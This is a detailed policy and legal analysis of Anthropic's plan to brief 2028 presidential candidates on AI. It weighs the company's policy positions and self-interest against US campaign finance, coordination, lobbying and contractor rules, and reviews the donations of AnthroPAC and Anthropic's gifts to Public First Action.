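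The argument is coherent, but pacing now depends on it. A president who slowed American companies and then failed to control the chips would have given up part of the lead for nothing. Hot Air contends that this has nearly happened already, since one ranking put a Chinese model only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, criticizes the paper on different grounds, accusing the company of treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine and ignoring evidence against them. A candidate who heard only Anthropic's account might not learn that specialists dispute it.

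### Jobs and energy

Voters may care more about work and electricity bills than about biological weapons, and Anthropic has positions on both. Its Economic Policy Framework, also from June, covers workers who lose their jobs, the distribution of capital, and the social safety net, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework recommends that the government measure AI's effects on work now, modernize its systems so they can deliver help quickly, and match its response to the amount of disruption.

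Amodei's essay from the same month is more specific. According to the summary in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026), he suggested wage insurance (which replaces part of the pay someone loses by having to take a lower-paid job), tax credits for employers that keep their staff, and longer-term income support. The proposals are fairly tentative, and a candidate would have to decide how to pay for them. Anthropic says it is investing $350 million in policy trials, partnerships and related research.

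On energy, Anthropic wants faster permits for geothermal, natural gas and nuclear projects and for the long power lines that supply data centers. It has promised to pay for the electricity price increases its own data centers cause and for the power lines and substations they need, and it thinks the whole industry should do the same. A candidate could adopt that last idea without accepting anything else in the briefing.

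### Who would pay, and what Anthropic might gain

Most of these proposals would affect Anthropic's business, some of them in both directions. The entries below are inferences from the proposals.

| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | How it could help Anthropic | How it could hurt Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, disclosure and outside evaluation | Large AI developers | It already does much of this, so some rivals would have more to change | Unflattering public reviews, and fines based on global revenue |
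| Power to block models | Developers of blocked models, and their customers | A less careful rival might lose a release | Its own models could be blocked |
| Waiting periods and pacing | Leading developers, and people waiting for AI's benefits | Slower challenges to its position | Later products, while payments for computing power continue |
| Controls on chips and distillation | Chip and equipment makers that sell to China, and Chinese developers | Weaker foreign competition and less copying of Claude | Possible Chinese retaliation against its suppliers |
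| Support for workers | Taxpayers or employers, depending on the design | Less public hostility to AI | Higher taxes, if AI companies had to pay |
| Faster energy permits | Communities near new plants and power lines | Quicker access to electricity | Larger bills under its pledge to cover grid costs |

The controls on China and the energy permits fit Anthropic's interests most closely. It competes with Chinese developers and needs a lot of electricity, so it would probably want both even if it didn't care about safety. The arguments may still be right, but a campaign would be wise to hear them from someone else too.

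Pacing is harder to judge. Amodei argued in September that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but observed that Anthropic was winning it, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown suits the leading company better than its rivals. But it would also delay Anthropic's own products while the company has hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares were up about 8% on the day of the November essay, although many things move a newly listed stock.

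In October 2025 David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain. Amodei replied that the California law he supported applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. His reply answers the concern about startups well, but a large competitor that has done less safety work would still have to spend more to comply.

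Other positions are difficult to explain by self-interest. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed every safety rule. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would more likely ask that obeying the rules shield it from such lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed strongly with Amodei on liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a generally critical review.

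### Testing the word "education"

Anthropic wants candidates to understand "the technology and the case for governing it well". Its staff can teach the technology, but "the case for governing it well" is a conclusion, likely to mean the proposals above in practice. A candidate could understand the technology thoroughly and still decide to leave the companies alone, or to ban what they are trying to build.

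One rough way to separate information from advocacy is to ask whether a well-informed opponent would accept the statement. Opponents can accept that Mythos found thousands of software flaws, but many do not accept that the government should be able to block a model. Forecasts are harder to classify. Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months and the expectation in *2028* that transformative AI will have arrived by that year are predictions, though they may sound like technical facts because they come from people who build the systems. Much of the case for urgent regulation depends on them. Staff could reasonably include such predictions if they also explained the uncertainty and who disagrees.

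UA.News reported that Senator Padilla has asked for a fuller explanation of the program. His request concerns the boundary between education and advocacy. He has not called for Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic could meet the request fairly easily.

Anthropic gives part of an answer in its job posting, where it promises to approach both parties, treat candidates on equal terms and report on its political programs as part of its public disclosure. It is also open about wanting to make a case. Candidates will know who is briefing them, and they can get other views from rival companies, including OpenAI, which has written its own memo to candidates. A democracy would gain little if the people who understand the most powerful AI models refused to talk to candidates who may soon have to regulate them.

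But "equal terms" is a promise about access. Anthropic could keep it by giving every candidate the same one-sided presentation, which would still be advocacy. A November 2025 posting for a federal affairs job also described a political engagement program in which Anthropic would support federal candidates "whose positions align with responsible AI development and safety". The new lead will likewise recommend recipients using written criteria that include AI safety. So a candidate may well suspect that agreeing with the briefing would improve their chances of receiving support, even if nobody mentions money.

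Outsiders could judge whether the program is education or advocacy by three things, starting with how the briefings treat rival views. A balanced briefing would explain why some people think the framework would slow innovation or give officials too much power, why Sanders and Casar want a ban, and why ChinAI rejects the account of China. Anthropic already trains Claude to treat opposing political perspectives with equal depth, and it has published its method for measuring whether the model does so. It could apply a similar standard to its own slides.

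The next thing to look for would be whether Anthropic publishes its briefing materials. The main policy papers are public, but a briefing also includes slides, demonstrations and answers to questions. Anthropic could post the standard slides and handouts, with a list of the campaigns it had invited and met. Campaigns might object to the list, because a meeting can reveal that someone is thinking of running, but the company could withhold each name until that candidate had declared. It would have less reason to hold back the slides, especially since Amodei wrote in November that "the public deserves to see our thinking, our actions, and our policy recommendations".

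Finally, reporters could compare what different candidates received. Anthropic has positions that appeal to each party. With a Republican, staff could dwell on China, and on natural gas and the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI, both of which the company has praised or supported. With a Democrat, they could talk about displaced workers, the right of states to pass stricter laws, and companies' liability for harm. Each candidate would hear only accurate statements of company policy and might leave thinking that Anthropic was mostly on their side. Conversations will differ because campaigns will ask different questions, but Anthropic could give them all the same written material. Each version would need a date, because the company's position changed so much between June and November.

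## What US law allows a company to do for a presidential candidate

Anthropic may share its views on AI with a presidential candidate for free, as often as the candidate wants, but it may not do a campaign's work for free. Much of the program's legal risk lies in cases that fall between the two. The FEC would normally settle such cases, but it has had too few members to do so since May 2025.

### When free help becomes a contribution

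The U.S. Code's *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations* bars a corporation from giving money, services or "anything of value" to a federal candidate or party in connection with an election. The ban also covers the primaries, caucuses and conventions that choose the nominees. Company officers who consent to an illegal contribution also break the law, as do candidates who knowingly accept one.

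The ban also covers free and discounted help. Under the FEC's *Definition of Contribution* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a campaign that gets a good or service below the usual price has received an in-kind contribution equal to the discount. If a firm charges a campaign $4,000 for research that normally costs $10,000, it has contributed $6,000. Paying people's salaries while they work for a campaign also counts as a contribution. An Anthropic researcher could help a campaign during vacation, or make up the hours later, but the company couldn't lend the researcher to a campaign for six weeks on full pay.

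An ordinary briefing is probably not a contribution. The regulations define a contribution as something given "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election, and Anthropic can argue that its purpose is to influence what candidates know and do about AI, whoever wins. The FEC also wrote its rules on company events and advertising on the assumption that companies will discuss policy with candidates.

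The argument that a company's help is legal weakens as the help becomes more useful to a particular campaign. An hour-long briefing on how developers test AI models gives a candidate information, but campaigns normally pay for work such as drafting the candidate's AI plan or rehearsing debate answers. Offering that work free to every candidate would not make it legal, and each free AI plan might be a separate illegal contribution.

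### The Microsoft and Google opinions

A company that is unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. Two opinions on technology companies are the closest precedents for Anthropic, though neither concerns policy briefings.

Microsoft wanted to offer AccountGuard, a free package of account security, to campaigns, parties and other customers at risk from election hacking. The FEC allowed this in *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018) because Microsoft had commercial reasons. A hacked campaign would damage its reputation, and protecting the accounts would give it valuable data on attacks. The FEC also gave weight to the offer's nonpartisan terms and to the free workshops Microsoft already ran for customers. But it repeated an older rule that a company cannot justify free services by the promotion or goodwill they bring.

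The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, pointed out in its *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018) that Microsoft did not plan to offer the same free service to non-political customers. The group also told the FEC that several technology companies had begun giving cheap services to politicians who could regulate them, according to Roll Call's *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018).

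In *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022), the FEC approved a Google pilot program in which campaign emails would skip Gmail's usual spam detection and each recipient would decide whether to keep receiving them. Campaigns would also learn what share of their messages reached inboxes. The FEC approved the pilot mainly because Gmail and its spam filter were already free to everyone, so the usual price was zero. It compared Google to Meetup, which had offered campaigns the same free service as everyone else, and distinguished both from CompuServe, which in 1996 had wanted to give away accounts that it normally sold. Approval was not certain, since an alternative FEC draft would have declared the pilot an illegal contribution.

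These opinions help Anthropic argue that the usual price of its policy briefings is zero, since it does not sell them. The argument is stronger if Anthropic gives much the same presentation to legislators and other groups. The company can also cite Microsoft's free workshops as a comparison.

Offering briefings to candidates on equal terms may not be enough to satisfy the FEC. It counted nonpartisan treatment in favor of Microsoft and Google, but both companies also had to show that they were acting in the ordinary course of business. Anthropic says the program serves a policy goal, and it has given the work to its political staff. If the FEC decided that some part of a briefing was a valuable service, Anthropic would find it hard to claim a commercial motive.

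A campaign can use the free version of Claude like anyone else. If Anthropic gave campaigns a paid plan for free, its position would be close to CompuServe's, unless it had a business reason and made the same offer to similar customers. A short demonstration like those a sales team gives any prospective customer should be safe.

Anthropic cannot assume that either opinion protects it, because the protection covers only activity that is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from what the FEC approved. To be certain, Anthropic would need an FEC opinion on its own program.

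### Before a candidate declares

Many of the early briefings would be for people who have not yet said they are running. The law calls the period when someone is exploring a run "testing the waters". According to the FEC's *Testing the waters for possible candidacy*, people in this period can travel and commission polls without registering or filing reports. They may not accept money from corporations or federal contractors, but they may accept it from a company's PAC. So Anthropic can do no more for an undeclared governor in February 2027 than for a declared candidate in May.

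The exploratory period ends when someone decides to run or starts to campaign. Signs include telling reporters the date of an announcement, raising more money than exploration requires, and taking steps to get on the ballot. Once the person has raised or spent more than $5,000, they must register, and their first report must cover the exploratory period too. Help that nobody had to disclose when it was given can therefore become a reportable contribution.

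A policy meeting in the governor's city is unlikely to cause legal trouble. Flying the governor to San Francisco to meet Anthropic's executives and potential donors would be much riskier, because travel and fundraising are typical ways to explore a candidacy.

Outside groups cannot pay for the exploration instead. The National Law Review's *Federal Election Commission Provides Some Answers to Candidates and Super PACs* concluded from a 2015 FEC opinion that the rules seem to rule out super PACs and 501(c)(4) organizations set up for that purpose. But enforcement can take years. In March 2015, watchdogs complained that Scott Walker, then governor of Wisconsin, was using an outside group's resources to prepare a presidential run. The FEC did not find reason to believe that his campaign had accepted illegal contributions until May 2019, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *How Candidates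 Use Election Spending Vehicles to Test the Waters*.

### Company events and fundraising

The eCFR's *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity* sets stricter rules for when a candidate comes to speak at the company, and these depend on the audience. A company has wide freedom when the audience is its "restricted class", meaning its shareholders, its executives and its salaried managers and professionals, along with their families. It can invite one candidate to speak, turn away the rivals, and urge the audience to vote for the guest. Engineers count as professionals, so this class probably includes much of Anthropic's staff. Since November it has probably also included many public shareholders.

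If the company lets a presidential candidate address other employees, it must give a similar opportunity to any rival who asks and meets objective criteria set beforehand. It can't give one candidate more time or a much better location unless equal treatment is clearly impractical. Staff may discuss the format and the candidate's positions with the campaign, but not the campaign's plans or needs.

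None of these rules apply to a private briefing at a campaign's headquarters, so Anthropic's promise of "equal terms" goes beyond what they require, which is to its credit. Anthropic has not yet published a definition of "equal terms". The rules for employee events would be a sensible model for one, with criteria fixed in advance and similar time for every campaign that wants it.

The company must also keep briefings separate from fundraising. Executives may not order their staff to organize a fundraiser for a candidate, or use a customer list to invite guests, unless the company receives fair payment in advance. Executives also may not collect checks for the candidate after a talk to employees.

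### How coordination works

An advertisement about a candidate can become an in-kind contribution even if the campaign never receives any money. This happens when an outside group coordinates the ad with the campaign. The eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?* sets three tests, and an ad must meet all of them:

1. Someone other than the campaign or its party pays for at least part of the ad.
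2. The ad has a certain kind of content. It might urge people to vote for the candidate or reuse the campaign's own material. For presidential candidates, merely mentioning the candidate is enough if the ad runs in a state during the 120 days before that state's primary, or at any time from then until the general election.
3. The campaign was involved in a certain way. It might have suggested the ad, taken part in decisions about its content or timing, or told the sponsor about its plans or needs in a discussion that materially affected the ad. A shared vendor or former campaign employee can also create the link by passing on such information.

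The 120-day window makes the content test easy to meet. For the Democratic primary in South Carolina, the window opens on September 24, 2027. An ad that runs there that October and thanks a Democratic candidate for supporting AI testing could qualify even if it never mentions the election. The campaign and the sponsor don't need to have made an agreement.

Under one exception, a campaign can answer questions about its policy positions, as long as the answer doesn't discuss its plans or needs. Under another, a sponsor can use publicly available information, but the FEC doesn't apply this exception to an ad that the campaign requested or suggested.

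On June 30, 2026, in NRSC v. FEC, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. As the FEC explains in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts restrictions on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of such an exchange.

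The Supreme Court's ruling on coordinated spending gave companies no new right to help candidates. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) says the ruling leaves the limits on corporate PACs unchanged. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* notes that other restrictions on coordinated spending remain. But a party can now do more for its nominee with the money it raises, and opponents of the remaining limits will probably use the Court's reasoning to challenge them.

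### One office with several roles

Anthropic's new lead will brief campaigns, collect political intelligence and help recommend who gets AnthroPAC's money. The company also funds Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to super PACs. In May, Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of them, the Public First super PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

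This combination is legal. AnthroPAC can discuss a direct gift with a campaign because the law already counts and limits that gift. Its board can favor candidates who agree with Anthropic, but nobody may offer money in return for an official act. The legal risk begins when information about a campaign's needs reaches someone who buys ads.

Suppose that after a briefing in January 2028, a campaign manager tells Anthropic's lead that the campaign is running out of money in Nevada and would welcome ads about AI and jobs. The lead repeats this to a contact at Public First Action. Two weeks later, an affiliated super PAC runs ads in Nevada that praise the candidate.

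The ads meet the payment and content tests because the super PAC paid for them and they name a candidate shortly before the primary. The super PAC might reply that it never spoke to the campaign and that the lead was not its agent, meaning, under the coordination rules, someone with actual authority to act for it. That could be a good defense against a claim of substantial discussion, but it is weaker against a claim that the campaign suggested the ads, because a suggestion can count even if the campaign did not make it directly to the sponsor.

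The assessments in this table are inferences from the FEC's rules.

| Information | Who receives it | Likely legal effect | Useful separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy proposals | A campaign | None, if Anthropic doesn't do the campaign's work | Standard written material |
| A candidate's position on AI | Anthropic's briefing staff | None | Keep the conversation on policy |
| A candidate's position on AI | AnthroPAC's board | A direct gift is legal within the limits | Have someone else recommend gifts |
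| A campaign's advertising plans or needs | AnthroPAC, if it buys its own ads | The ads could become contributions above the legal limit | Different staff and a written firewall |
| A campaign's advertising plans or needs | A super PAC, directly or through Anthropic | The ads could become illegal contributions | No contact about candidates between briefing staff and the super PAC's network |
| Anthropic's own opinion of a candidate | Public First Action | Not coordination by itself | Keep it out of discussions about the company's gifts |

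Regulators recognize a firewall as a defense against a claim of coordination. The firewall must stop information from passing between the people who serve a campaign and the people who serve an ad's sponsor, and it must be described in a written policy that everyone affected receives. The defense fails if specific evidence shows that important information got through anyway. The rule covers vendors, former campaign employees and political committees, so AnthroPAC or a super PAC could use it, but it doesn't mention a corporation that merely funds a nonprofit.

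Anthropic's promise to keep the required separations is weakest on political intelligence, because the lead will share it with the company's leaders, at least one of whom has funded a super PAC. A written firewall would have to cover Amodei as well as the lead, and it should keep campaign strategy out of the notes from briefings.

If Anthropic hired someone who had left a 2028 campaign within the past 120 days, and then paid for ads using what that person knew, the ads could count as coordinated with the campaign.

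### When a briefing is lobbying

Campaign finance law applies when Anthropic gives something to a campaign. Lobbying law can apply even when it gives nothing, depending on whom the company talks to and about what. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, communicating with a "covered official" on behalf of a client or employer about federal legislation, regulations or policy is generally a lobbying contact. Covered officials include members of Congress and their official staff, the president, the vice president, cabinet secretaries and many other senior executive branch officials.

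A sitting senator who runs for president is still a covered official under federal lobbying law. If Anthropic's lead urges the senator to support an AI bill, that is lobbying, even if they meet at campaign headquarters and the meeting is listed on the calendar as education. Having the same conversation with a former governor, or with an aide who works only for the campaign, is not lobbying. The federal law does not cover a current governor either, but the state's own lobbying rules may.

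The lead would have to be listed as a federal lobbyist after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. Preparation for those contacts counts toward the 20%. Even if the lead stayed below that threshold, Anthropic would need to include the cost of the work in its quarterly lobbying reports. The public would see the total cost and a list of issues, but not which senators had received a briefing.

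As a result, Anthropic could give two candidates the same presentation and only one of the meetings would count as lobbying, even though the program promises equal terms. Anthropic could avoid appearing to hide anything by publicly disclosing both meetings.

Gift rules also depend on the office a candidate holds. House and Senate rules generally bar members from accepting meals from a company that employs lobbyists, with exceptions for some large events and for informational material. A senator could therefore accept Anthropic's policy paper but should not let the company buy dinner. If the dinner were for the campaign, it might be an illegal corporate contribution. Cabinet secretaries can generally accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from one source. Former officials face no such limits, but their campaigns still can't accept a company's money.

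### Whether the contractor ban reaches Anthropic

A separate statute, 52 U.S.C. 30119, bars federal contractors from contributing "directly or indirectly" to a party, committee or candidate, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". The ban lasts from the start of contract negotiations until the work is complete or the talks end, whichever is later. The FEC applies it to federal elections and has fined contractors for giving to super PACs.

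Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, the month of its first gift to Public First Action. It had also gained approval as a federal AI vendor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. The ban therefore very likely covered the company at that time. Whether it still does depends on whether any federal agency has a contract with Anthropic or is negotiating one. Even if Anthropic lost its defense work, the ban would apply while it was selling to a civilian agency. It is less clear whether the ban covers sales through another firm, because the statute applies to those who contract with the United States.

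The safest course for Anthropic is to assume that the ban applies. AnthroPAC can still operate because the statute exempts company PACs. Executives can still give their own money, and the briefings can go ahead as long as they are not contributions.

Gifts to nonprofits are harder to judge. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* raised the possibility that contractors could get around the ban by giving anonymously to 501(c)(4) organizations. But Anthropic disclosed its gifts and wrote that Public First Action cannot use them to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. The restriction surprised many people in AI politics, who had expected the first gift to pay for campaign ads, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

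If Public First Action honors the restriction, Anthropic has a strong answer to the charge that it gave for a political purpose. The restriction still lets the nonprofit spend other donors' money on elections and Anthropic's on education. Critics may fairly object to that, but it is different from Anthropic paying for election ads.

### Conventions, transitions and inaugurations

The rules become less strict as the program moves from the campaign toward the new administration. Anthropic may not give corporate money to a party to run its convention, but FEC rules let companies donate to a host committee, a local group that welcomes the convention and promotes its city. Anthropic could donate to the host committee in Houston or in the Democrats' host city, though a reception there would still have to comply with the gift rules for members of Congress.

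A transition team that accepts federal support may not take more than $5,000 from any one person or organization. The limit does not apply to a team that declines the support, so a company could in principle give it far more, with less disclosure.

Inaugural committees may accept unlimited corporate donations. They must report gifts of $200 or more to the FEC within 90 days of the inauguration, and companies that employ lobbyists must also report their own gifts. Federal contractors, including Boeing, have given to past inaugurations. Anthropic's posting covers the program only through the transition, but the inauguration would be the easiest time to legally give a large sum of corporate money to a new president's supporters.

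### Enforcement without a quorum

The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to make most important decisions, and it has only two, both Democrats, so it can't issue advisory opinions, open investigations or impose fines. Its backlog doubled in a year to 307 cases, according to CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, told CBS that the standstill had led to "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see".

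That may soon change. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on December 1, 2026, and that the full Senate is likely to confirm them before Democrats take control early next year. The commission would then have four members, two from each party, and could approve an opinion or act on a complaint only if all four agreed.

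Anthropic could describe its briefings, demonstrations and division of work among staff to the FEC, and request an advisory opinion on whether any of them would count as a contribution. The FEC normally has 60 days to answer a complete request, so if Anthropic asked in January 2027, it might have a response well before the first Democratic debates. The request would be public, so it would also give Senator Padilla some of the detail he has asked for. The commissioners might deadlock, but Anthropic would still have disclosed its plan in advance.

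The company would be unwise to rely on the FEC's weakness. Campaign finance law remains in force, a restored commission can enforce it later, and the lack of a quorum does not affect criminal enforcement by the Justice Department, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The time limit for most violations is five years, so the government could still bring a case in 2032 over a mistake made in 2027. Until January 2029, the Justice Department will answer to a president who has tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude.

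## AnthroPAC and the other political money of Anthropic and its staff

Anthropic's new lead will manage AnthroPAC day to day, but the PAC handles only a small part of the political money connected with the company. By October 14, 2026, it had raised about $404,000, equal to 1% of what Anthropic has given Public First Action. Anthropic also gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and a turnout group in California just before the November election, and Dario Amodei and other employees have given millions of dollars of their own. Most of these gifts are on the public record, so a campaign offered a briefing "on equal terms" can look them up and may well judge the offer by them.

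### Who pays for AnthroPAC

A company may solicit contributions to its PAC from its restricted class, broadly its managers, professionals and shareholders, but not from the general public, according to the FEC's *Understanding the restricted class for solicitations* (2025). It may also solicit its other employees in writing twice a year, under the rules in the FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class*.

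Federal regulations (eCFR) allow Anthropic to pay AnthroPAC's running costs, including fundraising, so almost all of the employees' money can go to politicians. By mid-October, AnthroPAC had spent $321,669, close to the total of its gifts to candidates and other committees.

These totals come from Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026), one page of an online tracker of AI-related political money. The tracker copies FEC data every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Transformer's main donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, which is relevant to the site's commentary, but the figures come from the FEC.

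AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 when Transformer wrote about it in May, reportedly more than $275,000 by the end of June, and $403,937 by mid-October. About 50 employees, including two co-founders, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, gave the legal maximum of $5,000 a year. Their donations make up roughly 70% of the money that Transformer attributes to named staff. Others gave $416 at a time, apparently through their paychecks, which comes to $4,992 over 12 months, just under the limit. Most of the donors build or study AI models, though people on the policy and sales teams also gave.

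### Who decides, and by what criteria

In its April job posting, Anthropic wanted AnthroPAC's manager to look for candidates in both parties "aligned with Anthropic's policy objectives". The company does not appear to have published the names of the PAC's steering committee and advisory board members.

The written criteria on AI safety and democratic governance that the new lead would use don't appear to be public either. The AI safety criteria presumably resemble the policies Anthropic already promotes, but "democratic governance" is harder to interpret. Anthropic uses similar language on its policy page, mainly about countries. It wants elected governments to set the rules for AI and democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. A member of Congress might meet that standard by supporting export controls.

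It might also mean respecting election results at home, a more demanding test. AnthroPAC gave $2,500 each to Senators Rick Scott, Jim Banks and Ted Budd. All three voted in January 2021 to reject some of Joe Biden's electoral votes, Banks and Budd as members of the House. If the criteria cover such votes, either Anthropic wrote the criteria after these gifts or AnthroPAC gave more weight to something else. If Anthropic published the criteria, readers could see whether they cover such votes, and presidential candidates would know what the company expects of the people it supports.

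### Who received the money

AnthroPAC gave $198,250 to 81 members of Congress and congressional candidates, an average of about $2,450 each. Republicans received $104,000 (52%) and Democrats $94,250 (48%). It also gave $15,000 to each of the four national party committees for House and Senate races. Five of its six $5,000 gifts to other groups went to Democratic ones, such as the Congressional Black Caucus PAC, but several smaller gifts went to committees connected with individual Republicans, including Laurel Lee of Florida.

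Many of the recipients hold power over subjects that matter to Anthropic. AnthroPAC gave to the Republican chair and the senior Democrat on each of the House committees on energy and commerce, foreign affairs, and intelligence, and on the Senate intelligence committee. James Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received the most, $7,500. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024, received $3,500 each. The list looks like that of an ordinary corporate PAC that wants good relations with whoever is in charge, with some attention to people who know about AI.

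Senator Alex Padilla also received $3,500 and still publicly asked Anthropic to explain the presidential program. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, often mentioned as a possible presidential candidate, received the same amount. The lead could therefore brief a candidate AnthroPAC has already supported.

### The two $5,000 limits

An employee can give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported, but doesn't choose which candidates get the money. AnthroPAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election once it qualifies as a "multicandidate" committee. Press reports have sometimes confused these two limits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*, for example, said employees could donate up to $5,000 per candidate through AnthroPAC.

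To qualify as a multicandidate committee, a company's PAC must have been registered with the FEC for at least six months, have more than 50 contributors and have given to at least five federal candidates, according to the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)*. AnthroPAC easily met the last two conditions but could not meet the first before October 3, 2026. Until then it could give a candidate only $3,500 per election, which explains why that amount appears so often in its records. Risch received $7,500, more than the $7,000 an unqualified PAC may give across a primary and a general election, so AnthroPAC presumably gave him part of it after qualifying. A PAC must file a form within 10 days of qualifying and tell each candidate its status when it gives, according to the FEC's *Gaining multicandidate status*.

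The limits below are from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025-2026 federal elections*, except the last two rows, which reflect the general rules on super PACs and companies.

| Donor | Recipient | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | AnthroPAC | $5,000 a year |
| An employee | A federal candidate | $3,500 per election |
| AnthroPAC before qualifying | A federal candidate | $3,500 per election |
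| AnthroPAC after qualifying | A federal candidate | $5,000 per election |
| AnthroPAC before qualifying | A national party committee | $44,300 a year |
| AnthroPAC after qualifying | A national party committee | $15,000 a year |
| An employee | A super PAC | No limit |
| Anthropic | A federal candidate | Not allowed |

A PAC that qualifies as a multicandidate committee may give more to candidates but less to the national parties. AnthroPAC gave each party committee exactly $15,000, the limit for a PAC with that status. It made all four gifts before it could have qualified, so it could legally have given almost three times as much.

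### What a presidential candidate could receive

For contribution limits, all of a presidential candidate's primaries and caucuses count as one election and the general election as another. AnthroPAC could therefore give a nominee at most $10,000, with $5,000 for each election. A candidate who lost the nomination could keep only the $5,000 for the primaries. The $5,000 limits won't rise with inflation by 2028, because the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* doesn't mark them for adjustment.

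The committee that Biden and then Kamala Harris used for the 2024 election spent more than $1 billion. AnthroPAC's maximum contribution of $10,000 would have been about 0.001% of that.

AnthroPAC can afford to treat the candidates equally. Giving $5,000 to each of 20 candidates for the primaries would cost $100,000, about a quarter of what it raised in its first six months. But nearly all the Democrats who ran for president in 2020 refused contributions from corporate PACs. If the 2028 Democrats do the same, AnthroPAC will have to give to nobody or have its records show contributions only to Republicans, even if it offers every candidate the same amount.

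The sums are so small that AnthroPAC could stay out of the presidential race and give up almost no financial influence. Anthropic could then tell every campaign that a briefing has no connection to a contribution.

### The $40 million for Public First Action

Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action total about 200 times what AnthroPAC has given to candidates. The company chose to disclose both gifts, the first in February and the second in July.

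In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the money would support public education about AI and help supporters of safeguards organize. It mentioned no restriction on using the money in elections, and reporters concluded that it could be used for them. Birnbaum described the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates who favor safety rules. On the day of the gift, the group announced ads supporting Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) pointed out the group's ties to two super PACs, one for each party.

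Anthropic revealed in April that it had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. It disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the many articles that described the gift as campaign money. Transformer thought the silence had probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors took the group for a serious rival to Leading the Future. In July, Anthropic described the restriction more broadly, saying it applied to both gifts and also covered state and local races.

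Even with the restriction, Anthropic's money can free the group to spend more on election ads. Suppose an advocacy nonprofit has raised $10 million from donors who let it use the money however it likes. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, it must spend less than half its budget on elections, so it can spend just under $5 million on them and must spend the rest on other work, such as education. If a company then gives it $40 million for education alone, its budget rises to $50 million and its limit on election spending rises to just under $25 million. The nonprofit can now pay for all its education work with the company's money and spend the other donors' entire $10 million on elections, about twice what it could spend before.

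How much this matters depends on how much unrestricted money the group has. If it has very little, the restriction works roughly as Anthropic describes it. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, said early in 2026 that his group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer asked in April, a spokesperson would not say whether that referred to the nonprofit or its super PACs, or how much of the money could go to elections. FEC filings at that point showed only one transfer from the nonprofit to the super PACs, for $50,000, while the super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million.

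Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. Public First Action ran ads telling people that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Tax law does not necessarily treat such an ad as political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote, but it would still improve most viewers' opinion of Gottheimer. Anthropic could make its restriction more convincing by publishing the gift agreements and asking Public First Action to report what the $40 million paid for.

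### The $900,000 in California

Anthropic gave $525,000 to the California Democratic Party shortly before the November 3 election. California lets companies give to state parties. Anthropic also gave $45,000 each to Democratic organizations in San Francisco, San Mateo, Orange, Fresno and Siskiyou counties, and $150,000 to an independent statewide voter turnout group. The New York Post found the gifts in a state disclosure, and Attack of the Fanboy (2026) summarized its report.

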